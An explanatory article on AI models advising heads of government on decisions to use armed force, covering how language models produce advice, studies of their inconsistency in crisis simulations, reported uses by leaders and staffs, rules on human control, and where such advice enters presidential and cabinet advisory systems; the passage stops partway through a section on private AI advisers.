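# AI advisers in heads of government's crisis and war decisions

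## What counts as an AI adviser in a war decision

An AI adviser is an AI model whose output reaches a head of government or a cabinet, directly or through staff, as information, a forecast, an option or a recommendation. A person still makes the decision. The model may be a commercial chatbot that a prime minister uses on a phone, or a system that a defence ministry runs on its own classified network.

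The decisions at issue concern the resort to force, meaning the political choice to begin, widen or end the use of armed force. International law treats this choice separately from how a war is fought. The United Nations Charter limits when a state may use force, while international humanitarian law limits how its forces behave once they fight. Most writing on military AI deals with the conduct of war, especially autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets. The literature on AI and the resort to force is smaller and newer.

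### Who decides

In a presidential system, one person makes the choice. The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, but Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have ordered the use of force many times since. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and, in general, to end the operation after 60 days unless Congress approves it. The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

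In Britain's cabinet system, the power to use force formally belongs to the Crown, but the prime minister and cabinet exercise it. No statute requires a vote in Parliament. David Cameron dropped his plan for military action in Syria after the House of Commons rejected a government motion on it in August 2013, but Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in April 2018 without asking for a vote. A prime minister does need the support of cabinet colleagues, and each of them is briefed by a different department.

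Under both systems the leader decides at the end of a long process. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, list the usual participants: military personnel, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and the institutions of democratic control. Any of them could introduce an AI adviser. A cabinet might hear several AI-made assessments, and the international relations scholars Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, doubt that a US president would hear only one. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each could build its own system and send up its own conclusions.

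### How a language model produces an answer

The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The scores come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey for policymakers, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and slightly adjust its "weights", the strengths of its internal connections, after each wrong prediction. The model absorbs a great deal of information but still has no settled way of answering questions. In post-training, developers give it one by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding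 answers that people prefer or, for mathematics and computer code, answers that a checker can confirm as correct.

That last technique has no obvious counterpart for war, because nobody can look up the right answer to "should we strike first?" Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can establish it afterwards either, since a war that did not happen leaves no record. A model's strength in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its advice on force. Erskine and Miller write that language models "always make things up", with results that sometimes match reality. This is a fair description of next-word prediction, but it leaves out post-training, which pushes output towards the truth wherever someone can check it. The Safety Report makes the milder claim that current systems give false information "at times".

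Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer updates it. The context changes from one conversation to the next, and includes everything the model receives with a question, such as instructions, documents, search results and earlier exchanges. Part of the context is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a vendor or government places ahead of any user's question and that the user often never sees. If two ministries licensed the same model and one instructed it to offer only options that its allies would accept, their ministers would read different advice from identical weights. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and those steps become part of the context for the answer.

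The program usually picks the next word at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most probable word. The program divides each word's score by the temperature, takes the exponential of the result, and scales the numbers so that they add up to one. Suppose the next word in a memo could be "blockade", "strike" or "talks", with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 57, 35 and 8 per cent. At temperature 0.5 they are 72, 27 and 1 per cent, and at zero the program always picks "blockade". So at temperature 1, the next word would be "strike" in roughly one memo in three, and the rest of the memo would tend to follow from it, since every later word depends on the earlier ones.

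In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured how much a model's advice varies. They gave five models a fictitious crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, asked for a recommended course of action for the president, and drew 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1. They then compared every pair of answers on a scale from 0, for identical texts, to 1, for texts with nothing in common. Swapping in synonyms moves a text by about 0.08, and changing its meaning while keeping its form moves it by about 0.37, so the researchers took 0.25 as the sign of a real difference in content. All five models showed differences in content, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the inconsistency, because rewording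 the prompt without changing its meaning could shift the answer as much as random sampling did, and for most of the models more.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Their successors are far more capable, but their answers still vary. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models' choices on nuclear policy differed across repeated runs of the same prompt. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, 78 per cent of the answers that chose a nuclear option came from prompts where other runs chose a non-nuclear one. Even using the same random seed for each run does not guarantee the same answer. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, notes that a common program for running models can give different results from the same seed when it processes several requests together.

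*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model twice recommended a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents. The totals for each party hardly moved, yet 15 per cent of the individual recommendations changed. Stable totals can be enough for a researcher, but a president who asks once has no way of telling whether a second answer would have agreed with the first. Staff could ask twenty times and report the spread, which would be useful because inconsistent answers can indicate low confidence. Agreement among the twenty would prove less, because a model can give the same bad answer every time.

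### Sorting, summarising, recommending, deciding

AI can play four roles in a decision about using force. The most basic is sorting data, where a program goes through satellite images and marks the ones that show armoured vehicles, which junior staff would otherwise do. The second is summarising, where a model condenses a night's intercepts, embassy cables and press reports into two pages that the national security adviser takes to the president. The third is recommending, where a model proposes and ranks responses to a border clash for the leader, much as Shrivastava and colleagues asked their models to do. The fourth is deciding, where the system starts the action itself, for instance by answering a cyber attack before any official has seen the alert.

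The term "AI adviser" covers systems that summarise or recommend. It excludes systems that only sort, because an analyst still looks at the marked images and writes a judgement. With a summary, the model's selection and wording reach the leader, who may never learn what it left out. Sorting can still affect the decision, since an analyst cannot judge a vehicle that the program failed to mark. Erskine and Miller count the use of AI in intelligence work as an indirect contribution to war decisions that is already under way.

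The line between advising and deciding is harder to maintain. Governments have promised to keep a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons. The United States did so in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. A president who had approved the last twenty AI recommendations without changing a word would still satisfy these promises. Erskine and Miller fear that the leader's role could nonetheless shrink to "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that the leader can neither understand nor audit.

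The record of approvals does not show whether that has happened. A leader who approved twenty recommendations may have read every memo closely and agreed with all of them, or may have read none. These two kinds of leader would respond differently to a bad recommendation, so a government could tell them apart by slipping a memo with an obvious flaw into an exercise.

An AI system is still an adviser to a president who approves its advice unread, as long as no forces move without the president's order. If a strike goes ahead unless somebody says no within ninety seconds, the machine decides and the human holds a veto. A system whose advice is always followed still counts as an adviser, because a leader's habit of consent has causes that a government can study and change, such as time pressure or automation bias (accepting a machine's output where one's own evidence should have led one to question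 it). The next leader may also not share the habit. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that flexible, probability-minded leaders and doctrine-bound ones will trust, question or override the same machine advice in different ways. If so, the same system could be an adviser to one president and close to a decision-maker under the next.

### The road into the war room

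Erskine and Miller describe a shift "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room", and their argument does not depend on future superintelligence. Courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on AI to diagnose and predict. Leaders deciding whether to use force must also diagnose the threat and predict what the adversary will do and what would follow from acting or from waiting. States feel they must match their rivals' capabilities, and AI companies are keen to supply them. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements, through defence-industry partners, that brought their models into American national security work. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

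They conclude from this that AI will contribute directly to decisions on force, through automated self-defence or decision-support systems, and that this is "imminent and inevitable". Erskine and Miller had already called it inevitable in 2024. The word is too strong for the premises, because they acknowledge that governments everywhere have declined to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, so rivalry does not lead governments to adopt every use of AI. The case is much stronger for advice, since little stands in its way. The 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 51 countries signed, deals with weapons systems, and talks on regulation have seldom covered advice to leaders. Erskine and Miller still call their forecast speculative, though reported uses by leaders have since confirmed part of it.

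Their work was part of an Australian National University project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with money from the Australian defence department. The project's policy report, Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, names four "complications" that AI would bring to these decisions.

One concern is that AI could displace human judgement. Deterrence depends on states assuming that the people on the other side deliberate, hesitate and feel fear. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, imagines an autonomous underwater vehicle that cannot interpret a warning shot. Her scenario involves a machine that acts, but a milder form of the problem arises with advice if leaders accept recommendations without examining them or events move too fast for anyone to check them.

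Automation bias is another concern, as is the loss of skill in people who stop using their own judgement. The project's members disagree about the effects of decision-support systems. Neil Renic argues that they keep leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom that a decision to go to war demands. Karina Vold thinks they could help commanders by narrowing and ranking their options and by compensating for fatigue. Paul Lushenko ran an experiment on what leads American officers to trust AI in strategic deliberation. Such experiments are rare in this literature, which consists mostly of arguments and scenarios. His measured the officers' attitudes but doesn't show how they would act in a crisis.

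Another of the project's concerns is opacity. A government that goes to war owes its citizens and other states a justification, which it may be unable to give if a model's output strongly influenced the decision and nobody can explain that output. Sarah Logan adds that deliberations about war normally leave minutes and memos, which others can later use to hold the decision-makers to account, and that AI may replace these records with uncertainty. This seems only partly right for language models, because a system can log every question and answer, leaving a fuller record than most corridor conversations do. The log would show what the model advised but not why its weights produced that advice.

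The remaining complication concerns organisations. Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that as AI systems spread through a state's institutions, the state becomes worse at learning from outside criticism and so less likely to respect norms of restraint. Müller and colleagues look at the "integrators" who fit new technology into the way a government works. Their cautionary case does not involve AI. Senior American officials discussed an impending military operation in Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal, and a journalist followed it all because one official's phone had stored a wrong number. The encryption worked, but the officials had used a consumer product for war planning without adapting it, as a leader can also do with a chatbot.

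### The hope that AI could help

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who also took part in the Australian project, make the case for AI in a nuclear crisis. They start from the security dilemma, in which each side arms or mobilises out of fear and the other side sees this as aggression. They think leaders need "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the adversary is acting out of fear and recognising that their own actions may have caused it. In their brief for Erskine's report, they suggest that AI could strengthen this sensibility by searching historical and current data for patterns that human analysts miss. Their conference paper, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision-Making* (2024), adds that a system without emotions could present several possible motives for an adversary's move to a leader who has fixed on one.

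They argue that AI cannot build the trust that grows between leaders who meet face to face, and that relying on it heavily could leave diplomacy with little personal contact. They want AI to complement human judgement, not replace it.

Their evidence consists of thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and on Able Archer, the 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. Historians now know a good deal about what Moscow feared in both cases. In a new crisis, the adversary's fear would be uncertain, and the data may not show it. The benefit also depends on someone asking, and a leader who is certain of the enemy's aggression has little reason to ask. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a version that relies less on the leader's curiosity. It predicts that many specialised models will work side by side, including one that maps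 paths of escalation, one that estimates how the adversary sees events and one that looks for ways to end the fighting. The adversary's view would then reach the leader routinely, provided that the staff who combine the outputs pass it on.

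## How leaders and their security staffs have used AI since 2023

The public record covers staffs much better than leaders, because ministries announce the AI tools they buy but heads of government seldom say what they ask a chatbot. The quality of the record also varies. Some of it comes from official statements and some from named people describing their own habits, but the most important item comes from an unnamed official who spoke to a reporter. Official statements are easier to check because they come from a named person and office, but officials who present a new system usually want it to look useful.

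### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a Time magazine profile of President Trump published on 1 October 2026, reported that Elon Musk came to the Oval Office for a "clandestine" meeting in December 2025. Trump reportedly spent hours there questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and his legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces were then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026.

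Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026) reprinted the passage the same day. The sourcing is narrow. The passage attributes Grok's answer to one "official present", and unnamed "officials" said that Trump came away thinking the chatbot was "ingenious". Time published no transcript, and Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that the article carried no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Many outlets repeated the story, some under bolder headlines, such as Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026), but they all drew on Time, so they add no evidence. Four weeks later, AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) stated that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

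If the account is accurate, Grok was an AI adviser that day, though nobody has reported that it recommended anything.

Preparations were already far along. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on the day of the raid that planning and rehearsal had taken months. Defense One's *How 'Absolute Resolve' harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026) quotes him as saying the force was "set" in early December and then waited for the right day. *Inside the operation* (Liptak, Khurshudyan and colleagues, 2026), a CNN account based largely on unnamed sources, dates the preparations for the raid itself to mid-December. It adds that the plan to remove Maduro was under way before the first boat strike in early September, and that the CIA had put a small team into Venezuela in August.

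Accounts also differ on when Trump gave his approval. Liptak and colleagues at CNN place it in the days before Christmas, while a Reuters report in Dawn, *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces*, places it about four days before the raid. Caine said the final order came at 10:46 p.m. on 2 January. Time dated the meeting with Musk only to December. A conversation on 3 December would have come before the approval on either account, but one on 28 December would have come after it by CNN's dates and before it by Reuters's.

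Grok's answer could still have mattered. Liptak and colleagues report that Trump had at times worried about unintended consequences and about being drawn into a long war, and a forecast of cheering Venezuelans bears on that worry. He could also have called off the raid at any point before the helicopters left. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the senior adviser Stephen Miller had been building the campaign against Maduro for months, and Trump had told Maduro by telephone in November that he would do best to step down and leave. No published account shows that Trump was undecided before the conversation and less so after it, which would be needed to show that the chatbot made a difference.

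The forecast was also hard to get wrong. Time described celebrations in the streets after the raid, while CNN's reporters described deserted streets in Caracas in the early hours, closed shops and people unsure how to react. Both can be true in a country of 31 million people, and "many would likely celebrate" fits either. It was harder to predict whether Maduro's guards and army would fight and who would govern afterwards. Grok may have covered these questions in parts of its answer that the official did not pass on. But if Trump did conclude from this exchange that the chatbot was ingenious, he was judging it by an answer that most specialists on Venezuela could also have given.

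The question itself was sensitive, because a record of the president asking about Maduro's capture weeks before the raid would have interested Venezuelan intelligence, and Caine credited the raid's success partly to surprise. It is unclear which version of Grok Trump used, on whose device, and whether xAI kept a copy. AFP reported that two senior House Democrats have since asked the White House to preserve its chatbot records and explain who outside government can see them.

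Trump himself has confirmed very little. Reporters on his flight home from Ireland asked how he used AI, an exchange that Raw Story's *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires* (2026) dates to 13 September 2026. Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) quotes his reply: "I use AI. Yes, I do." Pressed for details, he said, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." This exchange is far better attested than the Grok story, but as Han observes, it does not indicate whether he consults chatbots on policy.

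### What other leaders have disclosed

In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used AI services, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His on-the-record account is good evidence that he used AI this way, though he chose which uses to describe.

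The remark caused a small scandal. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, which relays the Guardian's report, quotes the assurance from Kristersson's spokesperson that "sensitive information is not used". This assurance only partly addresses leaks, since a prime minister who asks how Moscow would react to a particular deployment reveals an interest in it even if the question contains no secrets. It also doesn't address influence, because an answer drawn entirely from public sources can change a leader's mind as easily as one drawn from classified files.

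In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The system was meant to analyse decisions as members made them, give technical advice and make policy more effective.

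This official statement, made at the highest level, describes an intention. It doesn't show what the system has advised since January or whether ministers listened. A cabinet seat also may not involve the system in decisions about war, because the prime minister chairs the Emirati cabinet, whose work is mostly domestic, while the president is supreme commander of the armed forces. Albania's AI "minister", which Prime Minister Edi Rama presented in September 2025, has an even narrower job, overseeing public procurement. The use that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, disclosed was also domestic. He posted an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a dispute over who may attend cabinet meetings.

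The disclosed cases show that leaders consult chatbots and are willing to say so when the subject is harmless. They are a poor guide to how often leaders consult them about war, because a leader who asked about a planned operation would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Chat tools for defence and diplomatic staffs

Leaders get most of their advice through other people, who now have chatbots at work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It started with Gemini. Later that month the department said it would add Grok, and in February 2026 it said it would add ChatGPT. At launch the site was for unclassified work, including sensitive documents, so a staff officer could use it to summarize a policy paper but not classified intercepts. In January 2026 Defense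 Secretary Pete Hegseth said that leading models would soon run on the department's classified networks as well.

Most of the three million people write contracts, evaluations and maintenance reports, so the total has little bearing on decisions to use force. The relevant group is the few hundred people on the Joint Staff and in the secretary's office who draft options for the president, and the Pentagon has published no figures for how they use the AI site.

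More specific testimony came from a lawsuit in which the civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that xAI's data centre near Memphis pollutes the air illegally. The Trump administration asked the judge to dismiss the case on national security grounds. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes a sworn statement from June 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley credited the government version of Grok with helping American forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That claim concerns the conduct of the war, but the other uses he listed are closer to advice. They include military planning, "report synthesis and generation" and "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning", which means testing one's own assumptions by arguing from the enemy's side.

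A false sworn statement is a crime, so the list probably describes real functions. But Stanley was also trying to persuade a court that the country needed the data centre, and so had a reason to overstate them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, found both the military claim and its use in court alarming. It is unclear whether any of these reports reach the president, and so whether they could inform decisions on force.

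Individual officers have occasionally described their own use of AI. Major General William Taylor, then commanding the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately" and that he was using AI to think through how he made decisions. He was talking about command and readiness, and the US and South Korean presidents would decide whether to go to war. But in a Korean crisis, the Eighth Army's commander would be among the first people whose assessment both presidents would want.

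In 2024 the State Department introduced StateChat, which uses technology from Microsoft and Palantir to draft, translate and summarise documents. A diplomat can now use a model to draft an embassy cable, and someone in Washington can use one to condense it. The secretary of state who reads the result may not know that a model was used at either step.

In Britain, a unit of government AI engineers built Redbox, a tool to help civil servants summarise documents and draft briefings. It is named after the red cases in which officials send ministers their papers. The government also gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That estimate does not cover whether the briefings got better or worse, which matters more to a minister who must decide something by evening. British guidance tells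 officials to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots, which protects secrets in the same limited way as the Swedish assurance.

### Intelligence agencies and what is known of China

By 2024, thousands of American intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarizes publicly and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions about it. The summaries cite their sources so that analysts can check them, but they can still be wrong. AFP mentions reports of an AI-assisted intelligence error about a Chinese vessel.

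The CIA has also built a tool more directly relevant to war decisions. Julian Barnes reported in the New York Times in January 2025 that analysts could question chatbots standing in for foreign presidents and prime ministers. The chatbots help with work the agency has long employed people to do, which is to profile such leaders using secret and public information and predict their actions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, discussed the project on the record.

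The CIA has released no test results, so outsiders can't judge the tool's accuracy. It may mislead because most of the text that a head of government leaves for a model to learn from is public speech, written partly to deceive or impress foreigners. A model of Maduro built on his speeches would have produced promises to fight to the end, but Caine said that Maduro and his wife "gave up". Secret reporting could correct for this, but analysts would most want the tool for the leaders on whom the agency has the least reporting.

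Evidence about China is weaker and mostly indirect. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that China's foreign ministry was using a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences to assess risks to foreign investment projects. The ministry confirmed only that it was exploring AI in its work. In November 2024 Reuters found papers describing how researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appear in Chinese military procurement notices from 2025.

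Papers and tenders show what researchers want to build and what units want to buy, but not what reaches Xi Jinping or the Central Military Commission, the party body through which he commands the armed forces. Researchers also have reason to exaggerate how close their prototypes are to use. Foreign governments therefore have to plan without knowing whether Chinese leaders receive AI-written assessments in a crisis. Beijing knows rather more about Washington's use of AI because software companies there issue press releases.

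### The rules

The main American rules date from October 2024, when President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. A framework issued with it lists uses that national security agencies must avoid. One item forbids them to remove the human "in the loop" from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule from the launch order to the advice that comes before it. Another item bars agencies from circulating intelligence analysis that rests solely on AI output unless they warn the reader clearly.

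Neither item keeps AI out of a president's briefing. A person satisfies the nuclear rule by glancing at a model's summary before forwarding it. An agency can omit the warning label if an analyst contributes even a little, because the label applies only to analysis that rests solely on AI. The framework also binds only agencies, so it does not cover a president who questions a chatbot with a friend in the Oval Office. The nuclear rule would not have applied to Venezuela.

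It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. Biden issued it under his October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. Neither step cancelled the memorandum, so its status depends on the review and on any later directive, which could be classified. Part of the memorandum has a firmer legal basis. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it United States policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A president cannot repeal that by executive order, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty for violating it, and it deals more with carrying out a decision than with reaching one.

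The understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 also covered only nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" and gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

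Bessent's version is broader because it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear. But it is one official's spoken summary, and being "involved" requires less of a leader than having "control". Trump's reported conversation with Grok would have fully complied with it, since a human asked the question, read the answer and gave the order.

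## Where an AI adviser would sit in a leader's advisory system

A president who questions a chatbot in the Oval Office, as Trump reportedly did with Grok, gets an answer that no official has checked. Most other advice passes through colleagues, committees and staff, who can object to it before it reaches the leader. The amount of checking an AI's answer gets therefore depends on where the AI sits in the advisory system, and presidents have arranged their systems differently.

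### Three patterns of presidential advice

In *Managing the White House* (1974), Richard Tanner Johnson sorted the management styles of presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon into three patterns. The political scientist Alexander George later developed the scheme, and scholars still use it.

In the formalistic pattern, advice moves up a hierarchy. Each department works on its own part of a problem, a staff condenses the results, and the president chooses among finished options. Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, is the usual example. He still wanted to hear disagreement. In *Presidential Decision Making*, Pfiffner (2005) quotes Eisenhower's advice to bring together everyone responsible for a question and "listen to them debate". The main risk of this pattern is that the staff will cut something the president needed to know.

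Roosevelt's pattern was competitive. He gave his aides overlapping jobs, sometimes set two of them the same task without telling either, and compared their results. No single adviser could easily control what Roosevelt knew, but the method took a great deal of his time and set his aides against one another.

John F. Kennedy preferred the collegial pattern, in which advisers work on a problem as a team and are free to question matters outside their own departments. The ExComm, the group that advised him during the Cuban missile crisis, largely worked this way. Such a team depends on the president's skill in running it, and members who get on well may stop arguing.

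Richard Tanner Johnson considered none of the patterns superior. Most presidents since 1974 have used some version of the formalistic one, according to *Decisionmaking in the White House* (Dickinson and Yuen, 2013). An AI adviser would probably enter a formalistic White House through the staff who condense papers. A president like Roosevelt would have an obvious use for a private chatbot, as one more source to compare with his aides' advice. In a team like Kennedy's, someone would more naturally ask the model in front of everyone.

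### How a paper reaches the president

The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum Trump signed on his first day back in office, sets out the formal process for moving a proposal through the National Security Council (NSC). If officials wanted to propose a naval blockade, assistant secretaries from the departments concerned would first draft options in a policy coordination committee chaired by a member of the NSC staff. The Deputies Committee, which brings together the departments' second-ranking officials, would check the analysis. Cabinet secretaries would then vote on the proposal in the Principals Committee, and a notetaker would record the votes. Finally, the president would take it up at the NSC, which he chairs.

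The national security adviser has great influence over this route, because the adviser chairs the Principals Committee, sets the agenda, decides who attends and directs the staff who prepare the papers. The memorandum requires the staff to present other officials' views with "accuracy and fidelity", a role that Pfiffner calls the neutral or honest broker. It also lets them add options that no department proposed. A member who thinks the minutes of a principals' meeting are wrong normally has three business days to object in writing, which would be little help in a two-day crisis.

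The formal process, then, gives rival departments several chances to challenge a claim before the president acts on it, but a president can skip them. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation, reported that Trump had cut the NSC staff by more than half, from about 200 people. In deliberations on Iran he relied on a few close advisers, and military planners had no part in the discussions before the war. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, officials told CNN that a broader council could have looked harder at that possibility, though by then the omission was easy to see. Two former officials also acknowledged that a small council can act faster.

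The broker's job has changed as well. In September 2026 Trump formally made Marco Rubio national security adviser while Rubio remained secretary of state. Nobody had held both posts since Henry Kissinger in the 1970s (KFBK News Radio, *President Trump Appoints Marco Rubio As National Security Adviser*, 2026). One person now runs both a department and the staff that mediates between departments. A reshuffle of that staff in June may have tightened Rubio's control over it, according to some sources in *White House to replace National Security Council’s Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, 2026).

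A British prime minister also chairs a National Security Council, but its members are ministers with their own departments, officials and seats in Parliament. Under the convention of collective responsibility, they must defend its decisions in public or resign, as Robin Cook did over Iraq in 2003. But they can only test the case for war if they see the papers. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq found that officials had written excellent papers that the cabinet never discussed.

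Israeli law gives ministers more control over the decision to go to war. The state can start a war only if the government, or a smaller committee of ministers to which it delegates the decision, votes for it, and the prime minister can lose that vote. But the ministers depend heavily on the army's intelligence branch, which prepares the national intelligence estimate. An AI model used by that branch could therefore influence all of them at once, while a chatbot that the prime minister consulted privately might persuade only the prime minister.

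### Four places for an AI adviser

An analyst in the Pentagon could ask the department's own model whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz after an American strike. Colleagues and supervisors would see the question and could check the answer against their own reporting and correct it. Other departments would see only the finished paper. The Energy Department's oil specialists could still object in committee, but they could do so more effectively if the paper marked which lines came from a model and what the analyst had asked it.

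The national security adviser's staff could instead ask a model themselves, either to check the Pentagon's paper or to write an option of their own. Only the staff would see the question. Unless they circulated the answer so that the departments could correct it, they would bypass the people who know most about the strait. This use becomes more tempting as the staff shrinks, because a model can fill in for a regional expert who has left, but fewer people would then remain who could spot its mistakes. Under the present arrangement, officials outside the State Department also have some reason to wonder whose view the summary favours.

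The table is the most open of the four positions for an AI adviser, because every principal would hear both the question and the answer. The treasury secretary could ask about the model's assumptions on oil prices, and the CIA director could say that a source in Tehran contradicts the answer. But the answer would arrive at once, before the lower committees had worked on it, and cabinet members seldom know enough detail to catch the errors their specialists would.

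If a leader consulted a chatbot in private, only the leader, anyone else in the room and perhaps the company that runs the model would see the question. Advisers could not correct the answer unless the leader repeated it. Even then, the leader might not say where it came from. If a president told advisers in the Situation Room that Iran would leave the strait open, without mentioning that the forecast came from a chatbot, they would take it as the president's own view, and advisers find it much harder to contradict a president than a chatbot.

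### The Carnegie workshop

Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh's *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024) describes a workshop built around an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The two, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, gathered experts on technology and on the region to discuss how AI would affect the speed of decisions, each side's reading of the other, groupthink and the balance of power between departments. The experts considered a hypothetical assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences.

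Officials often promise that AI will speed up decisions, as Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, did for military commanders in November 2023. The experts in the workshop asked how the assistant worked. They wanted to know why it recommended a course before trusting the recommendation, and they wanted to compare its recommendations with the views of the human experts present. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that AI systems produce new material as well as sorting existing material, and somebody has to authenticate and weigh the new material.

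China's use of AI could cause further delay. The group considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which might lead the public to demand a tougher response before anyone showed it was fake. The experts also found Chinese moves hard to interpret when a machine might have chosen them. This uncertainty could make a crisis more dangerous as well as slower. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved.

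The experts were asking about a system that was new to them. Officials who had used the same assistant every day for a year might not ask the same questions, and Chivvis and Kavanagh think that training and earlier experience could be decisive. Their article reports a discussion, but it does not give the number of participants and has no comparison group that faced the same blockade without AI. It explains how AI could delay a decision, but does not show whether a government's decisions would take longer. Some delay would also be welcome, because questions about the reasons for a recommendation provide a check that a private conversation lacks.

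The workshop's other main finding was that the advice a leader gets could depend on which department owns the AI system. Developers build their assumptions into a model, often unintentionally, so a Pentagon assistant might recommend different courses of action from one built elsewhere. The departments with the most money are likely to build the most capable systems, and the Pentagon's budget is more than ten times the State Department's. The Pentagon's view could therefore carry more weight in a crisis, even if nobody intended that.

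This argument needs some updating, because departments now mostly license commercial models. The State Department can buy the same model as the Pentagon, and their advice would differ because each supplies different context. The Pentagon has war plans, force data and far more staff to connect them to a model. Its assistant could give timings and losses for a strike on a Chinese port, while the State Department's could offer only a general account of how talks might go. A president comparing the two would probably find the strike better thought out.

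### Would a private AI free a leader from biased departments?

An obvious remedy for departmental ownership is for the leader to consult a model that belongs to no department. There is a good case for this, because human advisers have interests of their own and see a crisis partly through the organisations they come from, as Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Advisors*. Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, describes war decisions as bargains between presidents and the officials, generals and legislators around them. In a talk on her book *The Insiders' Game* (Brookings, 2024), she said these people have careers, policy preferences and separate sources of information, and can punish a president who ignores them.

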